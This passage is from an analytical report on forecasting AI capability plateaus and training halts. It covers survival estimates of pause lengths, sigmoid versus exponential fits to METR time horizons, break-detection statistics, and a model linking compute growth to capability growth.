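The GPT-6.1 Astra halt could last forever if it is defined as the absence of that particular model, because OpenAI could abandon the model and release a different one. For a forecast about AI progress, it is better to define the halt as the wait for something more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which a successor would end. The forecaster has to choose a definition before collecting data. Under either definition, the case adds nothing to an estimate yet, because the news of the cancellation came before the planned release date, and on that evidence alone the halt has a minimum length of zero.

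A halt can also end before the public learns of it, as the September pause did. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. Someone compiling the table on 22 October might have recorded a censored case of at least 32 days, nearly three times the true length. It is safer to count a censored case only up to the last day someone confirmed the halt was still in force.

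Disclosure also affects which halts are recorded. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only in an account of measures it had already taken, and Anthropic described its training pause once most of the exercises had restarted. Companies may have made other short pauses without mentioning them, in which case the typical halt is shorter than the table suggests.

### Three halts that lasted longer

Older halts in other fields lasted much longer. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues published a letter asking scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. In February 1975, a conference at Asilomar in California agreed that most of the work could go ahead under safeguards. The halt lasted seven months, or 23 months if it ended only when the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

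On 17 October 2014, the US government paused new funding for gain-of-function research that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. The US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, following two fatal crashes, and cleared it to fly again on 18 November 2020, 20 months later. European regulators cleared it in January 2021.

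Kaplan–Meier can combine these older cases with the 2026 halts. Six completed halts have usable lengths: 11, 14 and 18 days for AI, and 216, 616 and 1,159 days for the older cases, counting the recombinant DNA halt as ending at Asilomar. The estimate excludes OpenAI's hold on its largest run because it came from the same events as the two-week pause. Anthropic's training pause counts once, as a case censored at 21 days, assuming that is what "several weeks" means. On these figures, 57% of halts outlast 18 days, 38% outlast 216 days and 19% outlast 616 days.

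Those percentages are unreliable for forecasting the next AI halt. The older cases are in the sample because they are famous, and they are famous partly because they were long. The completed AI halts are skewed toward short ones, because a halt that began in June 2026 or later could have ended by October only if it was short. They are therefore of little use in estimating how long the unfinished ones will last.

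The curve's shape is more informative than its level. It is flat from 18 days to seven months because no halt in the sample ended in that range. The six halts that ended lasted 339 days on average, but each was more than 100 days shorter or longer than that.

### Separating short causes from long ones

The gap suggests that halts have different causes and that forecasters should not average their lengths together. A company may need a few weeks to repair its test environment, but a halt that depends on new rules, or on investors returning after a crash, may last years.

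The average length of a halt can mislead a forecaster who ignores the difference between short and long halts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 80% of halts are short, with a mean of 0.1 year (about five weeks), and 20% are long, with a mean of 6 years, and that each kind has a constant rate of ending. The overall mean is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.28 years, or about 15 months. Yet half of these halts end within about five weeks, and fewer than 5% last between six months and two years.

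Treating all halts as one group with a mean of 1.28 years and a constant ending rate implies that 6% end within the first month and 2% last more than five years. The true figures are 46% and 9%. A new halt is therefore probably less serious than the average suggests, but the average also leaves out most of the risk of a very long one.

At the start, the forecaster may not know which kind of halt this is. Its age gradually provides evidence, because short halts drop out quickly. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a halt still under way after *t* years is of the long kind is

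$$P(\text{long} \mid \text{still under way at } t) = \frac{0.2\,e^{-t/6}}{0.2\,e^{-t/6} + 0.8\,e^{-t/0.1}}$$

The table applies this to 100 halts.

| Time since the start | Short halts still under way | Long halts still under way | Chance that a remaining halt is long | Chance that it ends in the next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 20 | 20% | 46% |
| 1 month | 35 | 20 | 36% | 37% |
| 3 months | 7 | 19 | 74% | 15% |
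| 6 months | fewer than 1 | 18 | 97% | 3% |

The ending rate for the whole group falls steeply, even though it is constant within each kind. The expected time left grows from 1.28 years at the start to about 4.5 years after three months. A falling rate in real data therefore doesn't prove that halts become harder to end as they age, because the easy ones may have ended first.

These results depend heavily on the invented 20% share of long halts. If only 5% of halts were long, the chance that a halt is long once it has lasted three months would be 38% instead of 74%. The 2026 record can't settle the share, because all its completed halts were short and its censored ones can't be reliably said to have lasted more than a few weeks. Evidence about a halt's cause can be more informative than months of waiting. The forecaster can start well below 20% if a company says it is repairing a known software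 flaw, but 20% is probably too low even on the first day if restarting requires a new law.

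## Looking for a plateau in capability data

The most direct evidence about a plateau is how fast measured capability has been growing, which a count of AI winters leaves out. If capability growth had slowed, the time horizon and the ECI would eventually rise more slowly. But a real slowdown can take many months to become visible in the data, and noise or a test that has become too easy can make growth appear to slow when it hasn't.

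### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

Forecasters who expect growth to run out usually fit an S-curve, which rises exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling. The most common formula is the logistic curve, or sigmoid, which economists also use for the spread of new products:

$$h(t) = \frac{L}{1 + e^{-k(t - t_0)}}$$

Here *h* is the time horizon at time *t*, *L* is the ceiling and *k* is the early growth rate. The inflection point, *t₀*, is the date on which the curve reaches half its ceiling and stops getting steeper. Its percentage growth rate is then half the early rate, so a forecaster who defines a slowdown as growth below half the early rate would say it starts at *t₀*.

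Long before the inflection, the formula is almost identical to the exponential *Le*^(−*kt₀*)*e*^(*kt*). Early data can determine the product *Le*^(−*kt₀*), but not *L* and *t₀* separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the inflection one doubling time later leaves the early curve unchanged.

The table shows how slowly the difference emerges. It uses invented curves that start at about one hour and double every four months.

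| Months | Exponential | S-curve with a 200-hour ceiling | S-curve with a 50-hour ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.9 hours | 3.7 hours |
| 16 | 16 hours | 15 hours | 12 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 48 hours | 28 hours |
| 32 | 256 hours | 112 hours | 42 hours |

After 16 months, the three curves are still well within a factor of two of each other, which is about the error METR gives for its measurements. In general, an S-curve that has reached a given percentage of its ceiling is that same percentage below the exponential. At 10% of its ceiling it is 10% below, a gap nobody could see in noisy data. An estimate of the ceiling made before growth visibly slows therefore comes mostly from the forecaster's assumptions.

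### A sigmoid fitted to the time horizon

The best-known statistical case for a plateau is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), from the University of Pennsylvania. METR had reported that an exponential explains 98% of the variation in its logged time horizons, and that a sigmoid would put the inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons, in minutes, of the 15 models that METR classed as state of the art, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The inflection fell on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published.

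The disagreement comes largely from whether the curve is fitted to minutes or to their logarithms. A curve fitted to minutes minimises the squared error in minutes, so the longest time horizons affect it most. GPT-4's time horizon was about 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's was 137. A curve that gives GPT-4 twice its true value is off by 3.5 minutes, which adds about 12 to the total squared error, while a curve that misses GPT-5 by only 10% is off by 13.7 minutes, which adds about 188. The fit therefore depends mainly on a handful of models from 2025 and very little on those from the previous six years.

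METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the time horizon, which gives a doubling from 2 to 4 minutes the same weight as one from 60 to 120. This suits the data better than fitting the minutes directly, because errors in the time horizon are roughly proportional to its size. But it can make a plateau harder to detect, since a long exponential history can outweigh a few recent models that fall below the trend.

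### Base models and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer a reason to expect a bend. They split capability into the strength of the base model, which comes from training on large amounts of data, and reasoning, which developers add by training the model to work through problems step by step. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first model of this kind. In simplified notation, their formula is

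$$h(t) = \gamma_1\, b(t)\,\bigl(1 + \gamma_2\, r(t)\bigr)$$

where *b* is base capability, *r* is reasoning capability (zero for models without it), and the two *γ* terms set how much each contributes. When both parts are sigmoids, the base part has its inflection on 21 November 2024 and the reasoning part on 6 June 2026.

The two parts multiply, so one can take over as the other levels off. Ge and colleagues prove a general version of this for any number of evenly spaced sigmoids. The product of the sigmoids grows exponentially before the first inflection, grows at a declining rate between the first and the last, and then levels off. On this view, exponential progress has been a series of separate S-curves, and it will end unless there is another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. A plateau forecast based on this model depends mostly on the chance of such a breakthrough, which Ge and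 colleagues leave to experts on the technology to estimate.

The inflection date for the reasoning part is weak evidence because the last model in the data came out more than six months earlier. The data therefore end before the section of the curve needed to identify its ceiling.

They compared five curves by mean squared error in minutes. The square root gives a typical miss.

| Curve | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
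|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, sigmoids | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, flexible curves (splines) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The single sigmoid looks far better than METR's exponential, but it is the only one of the five fitted to minimise this error. METR fitted its curve to logarithms, and Ge and colleagues fitted their two-part models to the success rates on tasks. The bottom row shows how much the choice of fitting target matters. A two-part exponential model can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly by shrinking its reasoning term towards zero, yet its error is more than eight times as large as METR's.

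Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair for this reason. They also warn that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their two-part models have more parameters than METR's. Their assumption that base and reasoning capability multiply needs more validation, they say. The two components also leave out many other factors, such as better data and new network designs. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

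### The fitted ceiling and what followed

A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection. METR's time horizons for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 (about an hour) and GPT-5 in August (137 minutes) suggest that the fitted curve was at roughly 100 minutes at its inflection in early June, so its ceiling is about 200 minutes.

The published error also puts an upper limit on the ceiling. With 15 models and a mean squared error of 27.37, the squared errors add up to 411, so no single model can be much more than 20 minutes from the curve. The curve was therefore at most about 157 minutes when GPT-5 came out, and lower at the inflection two months before, so the ceiling can't be above about 5.2 hours.

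Including Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released days after GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, would have changed the fit. METR estimated its time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes on the original tasks, almost 90 minutes above the estimated ceiling. The curve's typical error was 5 minutes. METR's estimate for this model was very uncertain because the suite had few long tasks.

METR estimated longer time horizons for later models: about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March. These figures come from the enlarged task suite, so they aren't directly comparable with the fitted ceiling. Switching to that suite raised GPT-5's time horizon from 137 to 214 minutes, a factor of about 1.6. Scaling the ceiling by the same factor gives about 5 hours, and no more than about 8.

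The figure for Opus 4.6 is sensitive to the choice of tasks. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the figure by 40%, which would make it about 7 hours. That is above the likely ceiling but below the upper limit. Mythos Preview's lower bound of 16 hours is double the upper limit, so the single sigmoid has failed as a forecast. METR's long-run exponential was also too low, since doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 214 minutes gives only about 7 hours in March 2026.

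Even if one fitted ceiling proves wrong, there could still be a higher one. As in the invented example, a sigmoid with a ceiling of several hundred hours would fit the same data that an exponential fits.

### How fast the two measures have grown

The time horizon has been doubling faster in recent years. On the enlarged suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It later corrected a modelling error, which cut recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20%. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, small compared with the roughly eight doublings since the start of 2024.

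The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts at a task as the task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, added the uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't affect the doubling time, but one that varies with task length does. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR assigned stronger humans to the harder tasks, which would cause an error that varies with task length.

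The doubling time can also change because task length is an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty. It found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models crossed that range between 2023 and early 2025. If they had improved steadily, their time horizons would have grown quickly in that period and then appeared to slow down. METR's figures show no such slowdown, which suggests that underlying progress was speeding up.

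The ECI is a partly independent check. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that growth in the best score sped up by about 90% in April 2024, to roughly 15 points a year. It later estimated growth of 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index rose by 16.4 points a year from August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

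| Model | Date | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | by November 2026 | 174 |

The score for GPT-6 Astra comes from Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the latest record in *The Epoch Brief* and note that it is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. From GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, the best score rose by 24 points in about 15 months, or 19 a year. Scores shift slightly as Epoch AI updates the index. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 in *The Epoch Brief* in October. A two-point difference between new models therefore means little, but shifts of that size are far too small to hide a plateau over the whole 15 months.

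### Testing for a break

A structural break is a date at which the level or slope of a trend changes. The standard test, which the economist Gregory Chow published in 1960, compares one straight line through all the data with separate lines before and after the suspected date. For AI capability, the data would be the logarithm of the time horizon, or the ECI, plotted against release date. If *S₁* is the sum of squared errors around the single line, *S₂* is the sum around the two lines and *n* is the number of models, then

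$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n - 4)}$$

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so *F* tests whether the improvement is larger than noise would produce. With many observations, a value above about 3 is significant at the 5% level if the forecaster chose the date in advance.

Forecasters usually choose the date by looking at the chart, which invalidates that threshold. Someone who tries every date and keeps the most impressive result will often find a "break" in pure noise. Donald Andrews worked out the correct thresholds in 1993, and the one for a change in level and slope is about 6. His method usually excludes the first and last 15% of the data because a line through two or three points can fit almost anything. With 15 models, that leaves out about two at each end, and a plateau that has just begun would be among the excluded models.

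A one-time jump in capability is also different from a change in its growth rate. If capability jumps once and then grows at its old rate, extrapolating from the jump will overstate future progress, and the return to normal growth may look like a slowdown. In August 2025, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the time horizon's doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 in 2024, but noted that a one-time jump with OpenAI's o3 model could explain the difference.

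The same dispute arose in 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development), accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could be read as one jump at Mythos. That reading is harder to defend once unreleased models are included. METR had access to those models, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Outsiders can't fully check the wider assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

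Regime-switching models suit plateaus better than models with a single break, because they allow growth to recover. James Hamilton popularised them in 1989 with a model of American recessions. For AI, such a model would have a normal state and a slow state, each with its own growth rate. Nobody observes the state directly, so the model estimates its probability from the data. The onset rate is the chance in each period of moving from normal to slow, and the ending rate is the chance of moving back.

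The time horizon and ECI data contain no agreed plateau, so they can't be used to estimate those two rates or the growth rate of the slow state. A forecaster has to estimate these from other evidence, such as the AI winters. The model then provides a consistent way to update the estimates as new scores arrive.

### How long a slowdown takes to show

In the earlier invented example, the time horizon doubled every 4 months and now doubles every 12. Suppose individual models scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of half a doubling, or a factor of about 1.4. After six months, the old trend gives 1.5 doublings and the slower one gives 0.5, a gap of one doubling, or two standard deviations.

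Plateaus are rare, so a score two standard deviations below the old trend can still leave a slowdown unlikely. For example, the probability that growth had slowed at the start of the period might be 2% before the new score. If the new model scores exactly what the slower trend predicts, that result is 7.4 times as likely under a slowdown as under the old trend. Bayes' rule then raises the probability to only 13%.

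| Months since growth may have slowed | Gap between the trends | Gap in standard deviations | Chance of a slowdown, given one score on the slower trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 doublings | 1 | 3% |
| 6 | 1 doubling | 2 | 13% |
| 9 | 1.5 doublings | 3 | 65% |
| 12 | 2 doublings | 4 | 98% |

Several models on the slower trend would be stronger evidence than one. If a new record came every two months and the three records in the first half-year were all on the slower trend, the probability would be about 31%. These figures assume that the forecaster knows the old trend exactly and that the models' errors are independent. If either assumption is wrong, detection takes longer.

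Repeated checking also produces false alarms. A model has about a 2.3% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations below an unchanged trend. Someone who announces a slowdown whenever this happens has a 37% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 releases.

### When the measure reaches its ceiling

All of this assumes that the test can still measure the best models. Suppose the time horizon is 12 hours when growth slows, and the suite can't measure anything above 16. Six months later, the horizon would be 34 hours on the old trend and 17 on the slower one. METR would report "at least 16 hours" in both cases, so the data would not show the gap of one doubling, and waiting another year would not help. The suite could still provide evidence of a complete stall, because the horizon would stay near 12 hours.

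This is close to what happened in 2026. METR's January update increased the number of tasks that take humans eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but METR (2026) still described the suite as "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February. Uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans also matters most near the upper limit of what the suite can measure. METR's analysis in March suggested that correcting for it could lower the best models' time horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction was possible.

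In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. A single round of tests can't show whether models are improving at this.

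Records of real work also avoid the ceiling. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) compares two estimates of the task length AI can complete with 80% success. An extrapolation from ECI scores gave 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September, 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal data. He also argues that the internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied.

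The large gap in level isn't evidence of a plateau, and OpenAI's figures show rapid growth at lower success rates. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that between March and October, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take people two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on those that take four to eight. In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had on tasks half as long in March, so the task length at a constant success rate had more than doubled in seven months, unless staff had started assigning easier work.

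Progress in the same data can look fast or slow depending on the unit of measurement. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers rated AI output on thousands of text-based tasks from ordinary jobs. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on 1.5-hour tasks rose from about 60% to 70%. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of tasks models could complete at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while the failure rate would take 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve.

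Both figures are correct because success hardly depends on task length in their data. Doubling the length lowers the log-odds of success by only about 0.08, while the rise from 60% to 70% increases them by 0.44, which offsets more than five doublings. A small error in the success rate would therefore shift the estimated task length by several doublings, so a plateau forecast based on these tasks should use the success rate instead.

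### Two false alarms

In November 2024, The Information and Bloomberg reported that leading AI companies were getting smaller gains than expected from larger base models. Many commentators concluded that AI had hit a "scaling wall". A month later, OpenAI demonstrated o3, which did far better on benchmarks than expected. Wildeford recalls in *GPT-5*, however, that o3's eventual release was slow and underwhelming by comparison. The ECI's faster growth had begun months before the reports and continued after them.

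The reports may still have been right about base models. Redwood Research's post also found that making base models bigger seemed to bring smaller gains than in the past, and Ge and colleagues date the inflection in base capability to the same month, November 2024. The mistake was to infer a plateau in overall capability from a slowdown in one source of progress, just as developers were starting to use another.

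The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the idea of a plateau. Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, describes the launch as disappointing, with only marginal benchmark gains over the previous model. The best ECI score rose by about 8 points in the eight months from o1 to GPT-5, a rate of 12 a year, slightly below the new trend of 14 to 15. This gives the idea some support, but the shortfall was only about two points, no more than the index can shift between editions, and METR measured a record time horizon for GPT-5.

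Some forecasters adjusted more carefully. Redwood Research's post said that a time horizon of eight hours had seemed possible by then. After GPT-5, it lowered the probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and predicted a doubling time of about 170 days for the next two years. This forecast of steady progress proved too slow for the following six months. Starting from GPT-5's time horizon of 214 minutes, it implies about 7.5 hours by February 2026, when METR's figure for Opus 4.6 was 12 hours.

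According to Landymore, Google's Gemini 3 restored some faith in the industry in November 2025, and doubts shifted from AI in general to OpenAI's ability to lead it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio still saw a "clear possibility" that AI would hit a wall, but considered it unlikely.

In both episodes, people announced a plateau before it had lasted long enough to meet a 12-month minimum. Two mistaken claims are too few to estimate how often such announcements are wrong, and these two are well known partly because progress continued so visibly afterwards. Still, they are a reason to treat a disappointing flagship model as one noisy data point.

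## Forecasting the effect of slower compute growth

Trend data can show a slowdown only after it has begun. Forecasting one requires a model of what drives progress and a forecast of those drivers. The easiest driver to measure is compute, the amount of calculation that developers use to train AI models and run experiments. Compute depends on chips, electricity and money, and any of these could run short before 2030.

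*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model that uses a forecast of compute to forecast METR's time horizon. Its main result is that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth also halves growth in the time horizon.

### Deriving the result

The model starts from effective compute, which is training compute *C* multiplied by algorithmic efficiency *A*. If better algorithms let developers reach the same result with half the compute, *A* has doubled. The time horizon *Y* is some smooth function *F* of effective compute:

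$$Y = F(AC)$$

The growth rate of a product is the sum of the growth rates of its parts. Writing *g* for a growth rate (the rate of change of the logarithm), the horizon therefore grows at

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A)$$

where *γ* is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Better algorithms come from experiments, which use their own compute, *E*. Whitfill and colleagues borrow a standard formula from the economics of research:

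$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here *λ* sets how much extra experimental compute speeds up discovery, and *β* sets how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms improve. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to *E*^*λ*/*A*^*β*. If the top of that fraction grows faster than the bottom, progress speeds up until the bottom catches up. The rate settles where both grow equally fast, which gives

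$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,g_E$$

With compute growing as quickly as it has, half of any gap from this steady state closes within months.

If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's research compute, both grow at the same rate *g* as the total, and

$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g$$

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this formula, that is possible only if *γ* was also constant, which makes *F* a power law. Each tenfold increase in effective compute then multiplies the horizon by the same factor. As long as *F* remains a power law, horizon growth stays proportional to compute growth.

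Whitfill and colleagues put *γ* at about 0.454 and use an estimate of 0.95 for *λ*/*β* at OpenAI. The horizon should then grow 0.89 times as fast as compute, and in OpenAI's data the two grew at nearly the same rate. That is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that compute growth caused the horizon to grow, because anything else that grew steadily over the same years, such as the number of researchers, would fit about as well.

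### A test on two model families

Some developers release a model in several sizes, trained with the same algorithms but different amounts of compute. Within such a family *A* is constant, so plotting the horizon against compute, both on logarithmic scales, should give a straight line with slope *γ*. Whitfill and colleagues tried this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. They inferred Qwen's horizons from benchmark scores and ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR normally does.

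A single slope fits all 30 data points fairly well. Once each combination of model family and benchmark has its own starting level, the slope explains 90.6% of the remaining variation (the shared-slope R²). But the points level off for the largest models, which fall below the line.

One possible reason is that Meta trained the Llama versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on the same text, so the largest had little data for its size. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same training result, given the best balance of data and model size. This raised the R² to 0.949. A more flexible curve, in which returns fall as compute grows, raised it to 0.972.

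They do not consider the test decisive, because it covers only two families and still shows some sign of falling returns. It also checks only the effect of training compute, not the link from experiments to better algorithms, which accounts for nearly half of the predicted growth.

### How long the delays are

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute using OpenAI's spending forecasts up to 2030, which The Information had reported, and assumed that growth then continues at its 2029–2030 rate. They also assumed that hardware keeps getting cheaper at its 2018–2025 pace. In this projection, compute growth stays close to its historical rate until about 2028 and then slows.

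| Task length | Success rate | Return to compute | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| one week | 50% | constant | 2 years |
| one week | 50% | falling | 7 years |
| one month | 50% | constant | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| one month | 80% | constant | 7 years |

The delays are greater for longer tasks and higher reliability because these require more future doublings, and a slowdown lengthens each one. For example, a 50% time horizon of 16 hours that doubles every 4 months would reach a work month of 167 hours after 3.4 doublings, or 13.5 months. If compute growth halved today, each doubling would take 8 months, and reaching 167 hours would take 27 months. The halving is hypothetical, but 16 hours is METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview, and 4 months is close to METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023.

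Suppose that compute growth halves only after a year. The horizon has doubled three times by then, so it reaches a work month less than two months late. A work year of 2,000 hours takes seven doublings, four of them after the slowdown, so the horizon reaches it 16 months late. The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, so it has more doublings left at any given date.

Halving the growth rate gives 1.5 doublings a year, exactly the cut-off for a plateau defined as growth below half the recent rate. Under this model, forecasting such a plateau means forecasting that compute growth will fall by more than half and stay that low for at least the plateau's minimum length.

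### Researchers and self-improving software

The basic model treats compute as the only input to better algorithms. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add human researchers, with weights of 0.67 for labour and 0.33 for compute in the production of ideas. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, and the horizon reaches one work month in about 25 months instead of 27. Adding labour makes little difference because training compute still raises the horizon directly, and because OpenAI's staff has been growing only 1.6-fold a year. Hiring would probably slow along with compute, since the same investors pay for both.

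A survey at OpenAI suggests that the weight of 0.67 may be too high. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their AI coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. If the two losses are equally bad, then 0.7^(1−*α*) = 0.6^*α*, where *α* is the weight of labour. This gives weights of about 0.41 for labour and 0.59 for compute. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but these support the model's emphasis on compute.

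Self-sustaining software progress would be a more serious problem for the model. If AI systems did the research, better algorithms would produce more capable AI researchers, who would then find even better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this possibility by assumption.

The extended formula shows when AI research could keep progress accelerating despite slower compute growth. If AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to effective compute, a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of 0.67 × 0.95, or 0.64%. Because this is below 1%, each round of feedback is weaker than the last. Progress is faster than it would be without the feedback, but it still slows in proportion when compute growth slows. If the further improvement were above 1%, algorithms could keep improving at an increasing rate with no extra compute, even during a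 chip shortage. The 0.64% figure is based on estimates for a single company, so the true value could be above 1%. How much AI already speeds up AI research is a separate empirical question.

### The path since publication

The projected slowdown in compute growth starts around 2028, so data from 2026 cannot test the projected delays. But the baseline for those delays, in which time horizons double every seven months, has already proved too slow. Extending that trend from GPT-5's 137 minutes gives a time horizon of one work month in early 2029, in line with the paper. Extending it from METR's figure of at least 16 hours in March 2026 gives early 2028, or spring 2027 if the horizon doubles every four months. Both dates are at or before the point when OpenAI's compute growth was projected to slow, so most of the four-year delay for that milestone would disappear.

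The faster growth also raises doubts about the assumption that horizon growth is proportional to compute growth. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to four increases the growth rate by 75%, so the model requires compute growth to have risen by 75% too. If it rose by less, something the model omits also lengthened the horizon. One such factor may be inference compute, which is used to run a finished AI model. Whitfill and colleagues count only compute for training and experiments, but developers can also raise the horizon by letting an AI model work longer on each task.

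AI agents' time horizons look shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's agents succeed on 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about six doublings short of a work month. At seven months per doubling, agents would reach a month-long horizon in 2030, and a compute slowdown in 2028 would delay this considerably. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a computer can mark as right or wrong, and so miss much of what makes real research messy. If so, a compute slowdown would probably matter more than METR's horizons imply.

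### What could slow compute growth

AI chips need large amounts of fast memory. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate by Jason Li that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. Even so, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* concludes that a shortage is likely soon if current trends continue, especially for agents that must keep a lot of text in memory. It forecasts higher prices for the best models, with everyday users moving to smaller models that improve quickly. A shortage would also force developers to choose between serving customers and running experiments, so growth in research compute could slow even while chip shipments grow.

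New hardware arrives in steps, which makes growth rates harder to estimate. A forum comment, *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, predicts that companies with access to Google's latest chips will take the next step up in model size in late 2026 or early 2027. It predicts that Nvidia's Rubin Ultra systems, which could run models of that size efficiently, won't be available in sufficient numbers until 2029, or perhaps late 2028. If this commenter's reading of hardware plans is right, a developer that depends on Nvidia could go two years between large steps.

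Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) reports that the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about what New York State needs at peak demand. If capacity doubled every year, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would reach about sixteen times that demand after four years. Developers also need permission to build. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that American voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November 2026. The count doesn't show how much capacity the votes blocked or how much of it developers can build elsewhere.

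OpenAI's revenue matters because the projected compute path comes from its own spending plans. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom shares each fell by around 8%. NDTV Profit rightly cautions that slower growth at one customer doesn't establish a collapse in demand. At an industry summit that month, 80% of those who answered a spot poll thought AI was in a bubble that would probably deflate in 2027 or later, according to the newsletter Newcomer. The respondents were founders and investors with much to lose from a crash, but a spot poll is weak evidence of what will happen. A sudden crash or loss of chip supply needs a different forecasting method from a gradual change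 in growth.

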